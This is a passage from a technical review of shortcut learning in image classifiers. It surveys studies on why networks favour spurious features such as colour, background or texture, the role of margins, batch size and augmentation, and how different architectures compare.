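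They tested the penalty on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits labelled by whether they are below 5. Random errors in the labels limited any rule based on the digit to 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. On the test images, a standard network scored 23.7%, a network trained with the penalty scored 68.4%, and a network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. The penalised network had still learned colour. When the images were blank apart from their colour, it scored 9.4%, close to the 10% that following colour would give. When the digit was visible, it usually determined the answer.

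This result is weaker evidence than it appears that the penalty fixes the problem. Colour predicted the label better than the digit did in the training data, so a network that relied on colour wasn't missing a more reliable feature. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test data to choose the penalty's strength, and they tuned the comparison methods the same way.

On CelebA, where the task is to identify blond hair and the shortcut is gender, a version of the penalty with four adjustable settings raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.35% to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. In a later study, an ordinary network with carefully chosen settings reached 72.8% on the worst group, so much of the gain depends on the baseline.

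### Why overlapping classes remove the preference

Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks stay close to the best possible rule even when one feature is much stronger. Their finding differs from these results because their classes overlapped, so no linear rule could classify every example correctly. Misclassified examples keep producing large gradients, and the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights instead of continuing to fall as the weights grow.

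At that minimum, the sum of (*t* − *p*)*x*ᵢ over the examples is zero for every input *x*ᵢ, where *t* is the label (0 or 1) and *p* is the predicted probability of a 1. Amplifying an input and shrinking its weight to match leaves this sum at zero, so after enough training a stronger feature has no extra influence, just as with squared error. But in the noiseless example, any positive weights classify everything correctly, so the errors never correct the classifier's initial preference.

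The 100 inputs in Hermann and colleagues' experiments were all combinations of two numbers, so a linear network also had no spare inputs for memorising the exceptions. A deep ReLU network can bend its decision boundary around individual examples, and fitting the exceptions this way could remove the gradient that would otherwise correct the preference. This may contribute to the bias they found in ReLU networks, though their experiments didn't test it.

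### Large margins can favour the shortcut

The preference for the shortcut can persist through very long training. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using a linear model with 300 inputs. The core feature always equalled the label. The shortcut matched the label in only 90% of the training examples but was ten times as strong as the core feature. The other 298 inputs were random noise. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples, but even after 50,000 passes through them, it scored below 40% on new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

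An example's margin, *yf*, is positive when the model's answer is right. If some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the rule that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest total squared weight. A strong feature needs only a small weight, so this criterion favours the shortcut, as long as the model can correct the exceptions without adding much weight.

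Noise can provide that correction. Suppose there are 1,000 noise inputs and the shortcut has a strength of 10 but fails on ten training examples.

- Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, so the total squared weight is 1.
- A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives most examples a margin of 1 and the ten exceptions a margin of −1, at a cost of 0.1² = 0.01.
- Each exception now needs an extra margin of 2. If we multiply each exception's noise by its label, add up the ten results and use 0.002 times the sum as the noise weights, each exception gains about 0.002 × 1,000 = 2. The cost is about 0.002² × 10 × 1,000 = 0.04.

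A rule that uses the shortcut and the noise together has a penalty of about 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature. Chance overlaps between the noise vectors increase the rule's penalty, but it stays well below 1. The rule works on the training data but fails on new exceptions because their noise is different.

Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut contributes more than the core feature when the exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut is strong enough and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. A difference in simplicity can't explain it either, because both features are linear.

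Puli and colleagues therefore proposed losses that aim for equal margins instead of large ones. In their linear setting, with fewer inputs than examples, a rule that gives every training example the same margin must use only the core feature. SD is one such loss, because it penalises scores that are already large. This result is compatible with Lim and colleagues' proof that SD doesn't remove the shortcut from a linear network, because the two use different data. Lim and colleagues' examples vary within each cluster, so there may be no linear rule that gives them all the same margin, whereas in Puli and colleagues' data the core feature varies only with the label.

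Puli and colleagues also tested these losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which references to demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over two runs. They chose each method's settings twice, first using validation data with group labels and then without the labels.

| Method | Group labels for choosing settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
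|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| SD | Yes | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 71.7% | 75.2% | 69.9% |
| Cross-entropy | No | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| SD | No | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 71.7% | 53.3% | 53.4% |

SD improved on cross-entropy in every case, which suggests that the loss affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. The results don't establish that unequal margins cause shortcuts in photographs, since a penalty on large scores changes training in other ways. Puli and colleagues also found that the learning rate and weight decay alone could change the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points.

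### Can a network leave an early shortcut behind?

Batch size may influence whether the first feature continues to dominate. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) modelled training as a game in which each example is a player. An example's strategy is to change the weights mainly through either the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, but examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

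Under the paper's assumptions, the shortcut strategy prevails in the long run if every update uses the whole training set, and the core strategy prevails if updates use small random batches. Small batches favor the core strategy because some, by chance, contain an unusually large share of core-strategy examples, which then reinforce one another. The assumptions are demanding because the network must already contain separate groups of units for the two features, and the small-batch result also requires the shortcut group to have received enough training relative to the core group.

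Li and colleagues tested the model on Colored MNIST. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation between the raw images and the digit class for 16.6%. The network learned colour first, but the digit became dominant later, so learning the shortcut early didn't stop it learning the core feature. When each update used the whole dataset, the gradients of the examples still grouped by colour after training, but with batches of 128 they grouped by digit. Smaller batches also reduced the network's bias towards colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it.

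This is evidence that batch size matters on one simple dataset, but small batches aren't enough to prevent shortcuts, because networks trained with them, as is standard, still rely on the background in Waterbirds.

### Using early errors to detect a shortcut

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early errors should be on the examples where the shortcut fails. Just Train Twice uses this idea when the shortcut is unknown. It trains one network, uses it to estimate which examples the shortcut fails on, and gives those examples more weight when training a second network. Correct-n-Contrast instead trains the second network to give similar activations to examples that share a label but seem to differ in the shortcut.

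The signal can disappear if the first network trains for too long. In Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, the model memorised the noise in the exceptions, so its training loss on them eventually approached zero, although it still misclassified most new exceptions. Correct-n-Contrast's published results on Waterbirds similarly depended on unusually strong weight decay to stop the first network from memorising the exceptions.

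Without group labels to tune its settings, Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments. On the worst group in Waterbirds, Correct-n-Contrast scored 60.0% and ordinary training scored 69.1%. These figures measure the second network's accuracy rather than how many exceptions the first network found, but they show that early errors are an unreliable guide in practice.

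Early errors can also reflect something other than a shortcut. In Lim and colleagues' experiment with smaller birds, the network first classified every image as a landbird, so its errors at that stage would have included all the waterbirds, even those on water.

### The core feature often survives

Many networks learn more about the core feature than their answers suggest. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird and background matched in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

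| Match between bird and background in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The background misled the network more when the correlation was stronger. Yet accuracy on grey backgrounds hardly changed, so every network could recognise the birds without the shortcut.

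This is why Izmailov and colleagues could improve accuracy so much by retraining only the last layer. But *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that this method, deep feature reweighting, needs a small dataset with balanced groups, so someone must already know the shortcut and have examples that break the correlation.

Pretraining probably matters most for the network in the last row of the table. None of its Waterbirds training images showed a bird on the wrong background, so it could fit them while learning little about birds.

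Networks without pretraining give a better test of starvation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained such networks on images with an easy digit in one half and a harder picture in the other, which was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the two halves matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier could identify the harder half from the network's activations almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. When they always matched, this still worked for the digits and clothing but not for the cars and trucks.

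Exceptions to the shortcut can strongly affect training even when they make up only 1% of the examples. Suppose the shortcut gives a score of 5 to the right label on 99% of the examples and to the wrong label on the other 1%. Each ordinary example has a gradient of 0.0067, while each exception has a gradient of 0.993. Multiplied by their shares of the data, the ordinary examples contribute 0.0066 and the exceptions 0.0099. The exceptions supply 60% of the total gradient, and learning the core feature is one way to reduce the network's error on them.

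A network can also memorise the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have done when they ignored the perfectly reliable slabs. Exceptions probably help most when a network can learn the core feature gradually, which it can't do with slabs.

The same reasoning helps explain why synthetic studies sometimes find that the unused feature has vanished. Once Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied on the easy feature, computing XOR would have done little to reduce their training loss, and they had not learned it in pretraining. Their image networks also suppressed some features that predicted every label. A feature is more likely to survive if the network learned it in pretraining, if the shortcut fails on some training examples, or if the network can compute it without much extra learning.

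### When a network needs both features

Learning one feature first doesn't necessarily stop a network learning another if it is trained to output each separately. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a fully connected network to predict two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, but it eventually predicted both perfectly on new inputs. Learning the easy feature couldn't remove the errors on the other output, so those errors still produced a gradient for learning the hard feature.

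The network nevertheless represented the two features unequally. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations they could predict from each feature. According to *Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by the same group, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing even while the network was learning the hard one.

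To test whether the order of learning caused this gap, Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more of the variation. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute a hard feature, such as XOR, in several ways. When they counted every pattern of the four relevant bits, instead of only whether the sum was odd, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in those that had learned both together. The order of learning and the variety of possible solutions therefore both contributed to the gap.

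A feature can account for a small share of the variation in the activations and still have a large influence on the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with each feature and could reverse the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. An analysis that keeps only the patterns that explain the most variation could therefore miss a feature that the network uses all the time.

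The feature that a network learns first is also not always the one it represents most strongly. With dropout and the Adam optimiser, some fully connected networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. In networks trained to report the colour, shape and texture of an object, colour was the quickest to learn and shape the slowest. ResNets, which have residual connections that let activations bypass layers, represented shape most strongly, while convolutional networks without these connections represented colour most strongly. But when the images contained three objects and the network also had to compare them, both types of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

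## Do different architectures pick the same shortcut in controlled tests?

Networks with different architectures usually rely on the same feature when several features predict the label equally well. They differ more in how heavily they rely on it, and in at least one experiment two small networks favoured different features. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence for a shared preference. It compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on the same images. Earlier comparisons were narrower. Hermann and Lampinen found the same preference in AlexNet and ResNet-50, which are both convolutional. Shah and colleagues found agreement among fully connected, convolutional and GRU networks, but trained them on data with no spatial structure.

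### Training images in which every feature works

Scimeca and colleagues modelled their experiment on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test of how flexibly people switch between rules for sorting cards. In the training images, all the features vary together. With three classes, for example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 only medium green ellipses and class 3 only large blue triangles. Each feature then has a predictivity of 100%, so the labels do not favour any one of them.

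The test images contain every combination of the features. Scimeca and colleagues score a network's answers on these images once for each feature:

acc*ₖ* = (1/*L*ᴷ) × Σ Pr[*f*(*x*) = *iₖ*]

Here *K* is the number of features, *L* is the number of classes and *iₖ* is the class that feature *k* points to. The sum runs over all *L*ᴷ combinations. Suppose that only colour and shape vary and that a network uses only colour. It gives these answers:

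| | Square (class 1) | Ellipse (class 2) | Triangle (class 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (class 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green (class 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue (class 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The network's answers match the colour in all nine cells, so it scores 100% on colour. They match the shape only in the three diagonal cells, so it scores 33.3% on shape. Likewise, a network that relies entirely on any one feature scores 33.3% on each of the others. A network that followed colour on a random 90% of images and scale on the other 10% would score 93.3% on colour and 40% on scale.

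Scimeca and colleagues used two image datasets, both at 64 by 64 pixels. DSprites contains simple computer-drawn shapes on a black background, and they added colour to the shapes. They tested colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three classes each, and let position vary at random. UTKFace contains photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and they used two classes for each label.

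### Which features the three networks used

The fully connected network had five hidden layers. The convolutional network was a ResNet-20, and the transformer had 12 layers and divided each image into 8-by-8-pixel patches. Scimeca and colleagues trained each network from ten random starting points.

On DSprites, all three architectures scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on every other feature, so those features had no detectable influence on their answers. ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On UTKFace, no feature dominated to the same degree, but all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The fully connected network's results varied more from run to run, though its ranking of the features stayed the same.

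On DSprites, colour had reduced the scores of the other three features to 33.3% for both the fully connected network and the transformer, so those features couldn't be ranked. Scimeca and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without the most popular feature. Scale then became dominant on DSprites and gender on UTKFace, and the order of the remaining features didn't change. They concluded that the preferences have "a common denominator that depends solely on the nature of the cues", and not on the architecture.

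The order also holds across many starting points. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on each dataset. All 100 relied most on colour in DSprites, on ethnicity in UTKFace, and on pale skin rather than an oval face in CelebA. The researchers then rewarded the networks for disagreeing with one another on images in which the features varied independently. Most of the networks that abandoned the top feature moved to the next one in the order. With one form of the reward, 13 networks switched from colour to scale and only three to shape or orientation. With another, 36 switched from ethnicity to gender and two to age. The experiment used only one architecture, so it can't show whether others would behave the same way.

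### The parameter-space explanation

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the shared order to how many settings of a network's weights produce each solution. Each setting is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Among the settings that classify all the training images correctly, those that use colour and those that use shape form separate regions, because the two rules give different answers on conflict items. If the colour region is much larger, training is more likely to end there.

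The reason to expect a larger region for colour comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They apply a general result about input-output maps to neural networks:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

*P*(*f*) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function *f*. *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this length exactly in general, so researchers approximate it, for instance by how well a table of the function's outputs compresses. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the architecture but not on *f*. Each extra 1/*a* bits of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

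Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this with a network that has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions from these inputs to the output, so each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all were equally likely. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. The probability of the *r*-th most common function was close to 1/(89*r*), so the most common one had a probability of about 1%. All the frequent functions had low complexity.

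The formula suggests why architectures might agree. A function's complexity doesn't depend on the architecture, which affects only *a* and *b*, so the upper limits rank functions in the same order for every architecture. But a simple function can be much rarer than its limit allows, and how much rarer may depend on the architecture. Two architectures could therefore favour different simple functions while staying within the limits.

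The bound also describes random weights, whereas a trained network's weights come from gradient descent. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training picks almost uniformly from all the weight settings that fit the data. Hermann and colleagues found that amplifying a feature's signal could change which feature a network favoured. This is hard to explain by complexity alone, because amplification barely changes the length of a program that reads the feature.

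### Complexity, volume and preference compared

Scimeca and colleagues estimated the complexity of each DSprites feature by finding the smallest network that could memorise its labels. They varied the number of channels in a ResNet-20 and recorded how many parameters it needed to get below 1% error on the training set. They also estimated the size of each feature's basin of attraction, the region of parameter space from which training leads to that feature. They trained a ResNet-20 on images in which only one feature predicted the label, shifted its weights by a random amount, and retrained it on images in which every feature predicted the label. The larger the shift a network could undergo and still return to the same feature, the larger the basin.

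| DSprites feature | Order of preference | Parameters needed to memorise it | Order by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

The ranking of the four features by parameter count matches their order of preference. Two unrelated rankings of four features would match one time in 24, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence. The parameter count for orientation is only a lower limit because none of the networks memorised that feature.

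Shape has a larger basin than scale, but networks prefer scale to shape. This counts against the explanation that complexity influences preference through volume, because volume should then predict preference at least as well as complexity does. It doesn't refute the explanation, because basin size is the distance a network can move from a solution before its behaviour changes, which is only a crude measure of the region's total volume. On UTKFace, basin sizes did follow the order of preference, although networks that started further from a solution didn't settle on any one feature within the 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining.

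The basin measurements also can't distinguish a solution that takes up more volume from one that is learned faster. A network that starts far from the shape solution has to relearn the task, and it may end up using colour because it learns colour faster. A second experiment avoids this problem. Scimeca and colleagues found curved paths between pairs of solutions along which the network still classified the training images almost perfectly, then checked which feature it used at each point. On the path from colour to orientation, the network used colour until it was close to the orientation end. On the path from ethnicity to gender, it used ethnicity for more than half of the path. This is more direct evidence that the preferred solutions are more common, but a single curve samples very little of a large parameter space.

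Training may also favour solutions in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. On DSprites, the loss was flatter around the colour solution than around the orientation solution. On UTKFace, however, the loss rose more steeply around gender solutions than around age solutions, even though the networks preferred gender.

### Does the preference depend only on the features?

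Scimeca and colleagues obtained the parameter counts from ResNet-20, so the counts show that ResNet-20 tends to rely on features it can learn with few parameters, but they can't establish that architecture is irrelevant. A fully connected network might need far more parameters to recognise a shape that can appear anywhere, since it has to learn separate weights for each position. A stronger test would repeat the count with the fully connected network and the transformer, then check whether each network relied on the features it could learn with fewer parameters.

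The agreement on DSprites may also reflect how easy some of its features are to detect. Almost any architecture can add up pixel values, which is enough to find an object's colour and to estimate its scale from the number of lit pixels. Differences between architectures would matter more for shape and orientation, but colour was so dominant in two of the three networks that such differences were unlikely to appear.

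On UTKFace, none of the three labelled features fully accounted for the networks' answers, although the networks classified images like those in training almost perfectly. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. The networks could instead have combined the labelled ones. A network that took a majority vote of age, gender and ethnicity would classify every training image correctly but score only 75% on each feature, because the majority differs from each feature in two of the eight combinations. If an unlabelled feature was involved, the shared ranking may leave out the feature that mattered most.

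Scimeca and colleagues also trained the networks differently, using stochastic gradient descent for the transformer and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, for the other two. The networks agreed on colour despite this difference, but it is hard to say why the transformer relied on colour more completely than ResNet-20. The comparison between ResNet-20 and the fully connected network is clearer because both used Adam with the same settings. Still, the evidence comes from three small networks and two collections of small images.

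### Six features in five convolutional networks

Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021), in *DiagViB-6*, compared more features and more convolutional networks. Their images show a handwritten digit on a grey background and vary in six ways: the digit's shape, position, hue, lightness, scale and texture. For each pair of features, they trained networks on images in which the two matched perfectly, then tested them on images in which the two conflicted. The table gives the percentage of conflicting images on which a network followed each feature, averaged over the other five features.

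| Network | Position | Hue | Lightness | Shape | Scale | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 72 | 62 | 39 | 32 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 74 | 57 | 41 | 33 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 72 | 58 | 42 | 32 | 3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 99 | 73 | 61 | 41 | 32 | 2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 98 | 74 | 61 | 40 | 34 | 2 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 68 | 85 | 72 | 33 | 28 | 10 |
| ResNet-18 with a shortcut-removal method | 99 | 27 | 43 | 60 | 51 | 8 |

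The first five networks, all trained from random weights with the same optimiser, gave almost identical results. The last two rows show much larger differences within a single architecture. The pretrained ResNet-50, in which Eulig and colleagues trained only the last layer, relied most on hue instead of position. The shortcut-removal method, which alters each image to make it harder for the ResNet-18 to classify, moved shape and scale ahead of hue and lightness. At least among these convolutional networks, starting weights and training method affected the order more than architecture did.

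The high score for position is surprising because the averaging step in ResNets should in principle hide an object's location. However, averaging doesn't reliably prevent a location shortcut because convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros around the image. Filters therefore respond differently near the edge, and later layers can pass this information on.

The results also rank shape ahead of scale, whereas Scimeca and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that digits vary in stroke thickness and texture, so the number of lit pixels indicates scale less reliably than it does for plain shapes. Eulig and colleagues caution that they chose the classes of each feature arbitrarily, so their results don't show that one feature is generally a stronger shortcut than another. Texture may rank last partly because it was hard to learn. ResNet-18 identified it only 62% of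 the time even without a competing feature.

Networks that behave alike when features always match in training can differ when the training data contain exceptions. When the features did not match in 5% of the training images, every network relied much less on the competing feature, but AlexNet improved least. It identified lightness correctly on 82% of conflicting images, compared with 93% to 95% for the other four networks trained from random weights. For texture, AlexNet scored 14% and the others between 32% and 47%.

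### Where architectures differ

Networks with attention layers are the clearest case of an architecture preferring a different feature. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, two small networks learned to classify handwritten digits whose strokes had a texture. When the texture had always matched the digit in the first stage of training, the convolutional network followed the texture on 90% of test items where the two conflicted and the digit on 3%. The attention-based network slightly favoured the digit, following it on 48% of these items and the texture on 40%.

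This difference may partly reflect how quickly the networks learn. The experimenters measured both networks after one epoch of further training on images in which texture was a strong cue. In a separate experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, two convolutional networks followed the texture on every conflict item after 48 epochs of such training, whatever their earlier training. The attention-based network might also have shifted towards texture with more time.

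In another task from the same study, with four shapes and four textures, a small convolutional network followed the texture on 88% of conflict items and a small vision transformer did so on 94%, so attention doesn't generally protect a network from texture. The networks in Eulig and colleagues' study and in Hermann and Lampinen's preferred shape instead. How an experimenter draws the features can evidently affect a network's preference more than whether those features are shapes or textures.

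Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, found that three architectures learned the same shortcut but relied on it to different degrees. They placed a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in each training image, at a position that indicated the class, and compared accuracy on test images with and without the patch. On all four datasets, removing the patch reduced accuracy most for a vision transformer, less for a fully connected network and least for a convolutional network.

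The size of these drops is hard to interpret. Every network was almost perfect with the patch, so the drop depends mainly on how well each one classifies images without it. Transformers often do worse than convolutional networks on small datasets even without a shortcut, which would also produce a larger drop. To distinguish this from greater reliance on the patch, Suhail and Sethi would have to compare each network with a copy trained on images without patches. They also found that a larger learning rate increased reliance on the patch in every architecture, so the ranking may depend on the training settings.

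A fairer comparison trains every architecture with every optimiser. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, did this for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, a variant of Adam. To find where in a network the shortcut arises, they trained two networks side by side that shared some layers. The shared layers learned from images without a shortcut, while the remaining layers of one network learned from images with one. The resulting change in errors on shortcut-free test images shows how much each group of layers contributes to the shortcut.

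Tsoy and Konstantinov found that no single group of layers accounted for the shortcut in any architecture. Early layers mostly contributed by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing information about the core feature. In pretrained networks, the dataset and architecture together explained 87.0% of the variation in where the shortcut was encoded. The optimiser and how often the shortcut appeared in training explained 62.3% of the variation in where the core feature was lost. Two architectures can therefore rely on the same shortcut but develop it in different layers, so freezing or retraining particular layers may reduce reliance in one architecture but not in another.

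## Do networks trained on photographs share their shortcuts?

Networks trained on the same photographs often share shortcuts, even when their architectures are very different. For example, a Chinese watermark makes both convolutional networks and vision transformers more likely to label an image as a carton. The effect of architecture is harder to isolate in these networks than in controlled tests, because networks of different designs have often learned from different images or by different methods. Changing the training of a fixed architecture can affect reliance on a shortcut more than changing the architecture does.

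### Texture or shape?

The best-studied question is whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, such as fur or a repeated pattern. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with conflict items, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, using style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. The networks had classified all the original pictures correctly.

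Their measure, shape bias, counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet scored much lower, at 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four relied more on texture than on shape, though the difference was small for AlexNet.

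Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks preferred texture because of their training images. A network limited to combining evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches put the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small details therefore predict many of the labels. To make texture useless as a clue to the label, the researchers redrew every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture does not force a network to prefer texture.

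### Architecture, objective and augmentation compared

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much several parts of training contribute to this bias. One was augmentation, which alters training images at random. Most ImageNet networks train on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the photograph. Another was the training objective. Some of their networks learned without class labels, for instance by predicting how far an image had been rotated.

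| Change | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Architecture: VGG16 compared with AlexNet, both with random crops | 11.2% and 28.2% |
| Attention instead of convolution in a ResNet-50 | 23.2% → 20.2% |
| Predicting rotation instead of class labels, ResNet-50 | 21.9% → 32.3% |
| Central crops instead of random ones, ResNet-50 | 19.5% → 28.4% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise, ResNet-50 | 19.5% → 36.1% |
| The same three with larger crops, more frequent alterations and longer training | 19.5% → 62.2% |

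The ResNet-50 baselines differ slightly because the experiments used different versions and training procedures. Augmentation had by far the largest effect, while replacing convolution with attention had very little. This is probably because augmentation changes how well each feature predicts the label. A small crop may cut off most of an animal's outline but leave plenty of fur, whereas blur and noise damage the fur and leave the outline.

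Augmentation may also explain some apparent effects of the training objective. A ResNet-50 trained with the contrastive method SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained on labels with the same augmentation reached 40.4%, so the reduced preference for texture probably did not come from SimCLR's objective.

Texture doesn't seem to be more available than shape in general. When Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on Navon figures, which are large letters made of small ones, both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. This suggests that the preference for texture comes from ImageNet, although small letters are a poor substitute for natural textures such as fur or feathers.

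Decodability also fails to predict use in the trained AlexNet. Linear probes on its last convolutional layer identified the shape in conflict images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, yet the network's answers favoured texture. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to decode, at 80.9% compared with 66.2% for shape, and the network's answers favoured it too.

### Problems with the conflict images

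Later work has cast doubt on the images and the score. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer copies colours and fragments of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over everything, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of the image. Networks may therefore follow the texture because its signal is stronger in these images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this explanation, because removing the background texture raised networks' shape bias even though the objects' shapes stayed the same.

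The human score may be too high as well. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which could have encouraged them to choose the shape when they were unsure. Many of the textures were also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify the textures and shapes. Agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

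Shape bias is also a ratio, so it can rise even if a network gets no better at recognising shapes. This happened when Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to predict rotation. It gave the shape answer on 14.2% of the conflict images and the texture answer on 29.8%, compared with 13.5% and 48.2% for the network trained on labels. Training with the strongest augmentation, by contrast, raised shape answers from 11.7% to 38.3%, so that network had become better at using shape.

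Measured shape bias depends even on which labels are allowed. Kim and colleagues found that when convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they gave the shape's label for 4% of conflict images and the texture's for 21%, on average. When only the benchmark's own categories counted, they gave the shape's label for 20% and the texture's for 30%. These averages correspond to shape biases of 16% and 40%, a larger difference than the one between VGG16 and AlexNet in the table above.

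### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature in ordinary photographs, without putting features in conflict, and measured how much accuracy a network kept. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by turning the image grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

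| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 94 | 61 | 91 | 96 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
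| CLIP (transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy on the six-by-six grid even though each piece kept its texture, so texture alone was not enough for it.

The comparison between columns is less reliable because the alterations were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, shuffling the pieces of a six-by-six grid left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter, at almost the same setting as in the main experiment, left about 52% of the texture. A network could therefore lose less accuracy in the texture column because more of the texture remained. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may reduce accuracy for reasons other than the loss of shape.

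The older result and the newer one can both be right, because conflict images measure which feature a network follows when two disagree, while suppression measures how well it performs without one of them. Suppose a network follows texture whenever texture and shape disagree, but can use shape when texture is missing. It would show a strong texture bias on conflict images and lose little accuracy when an experimenter smooths away the surface texture.

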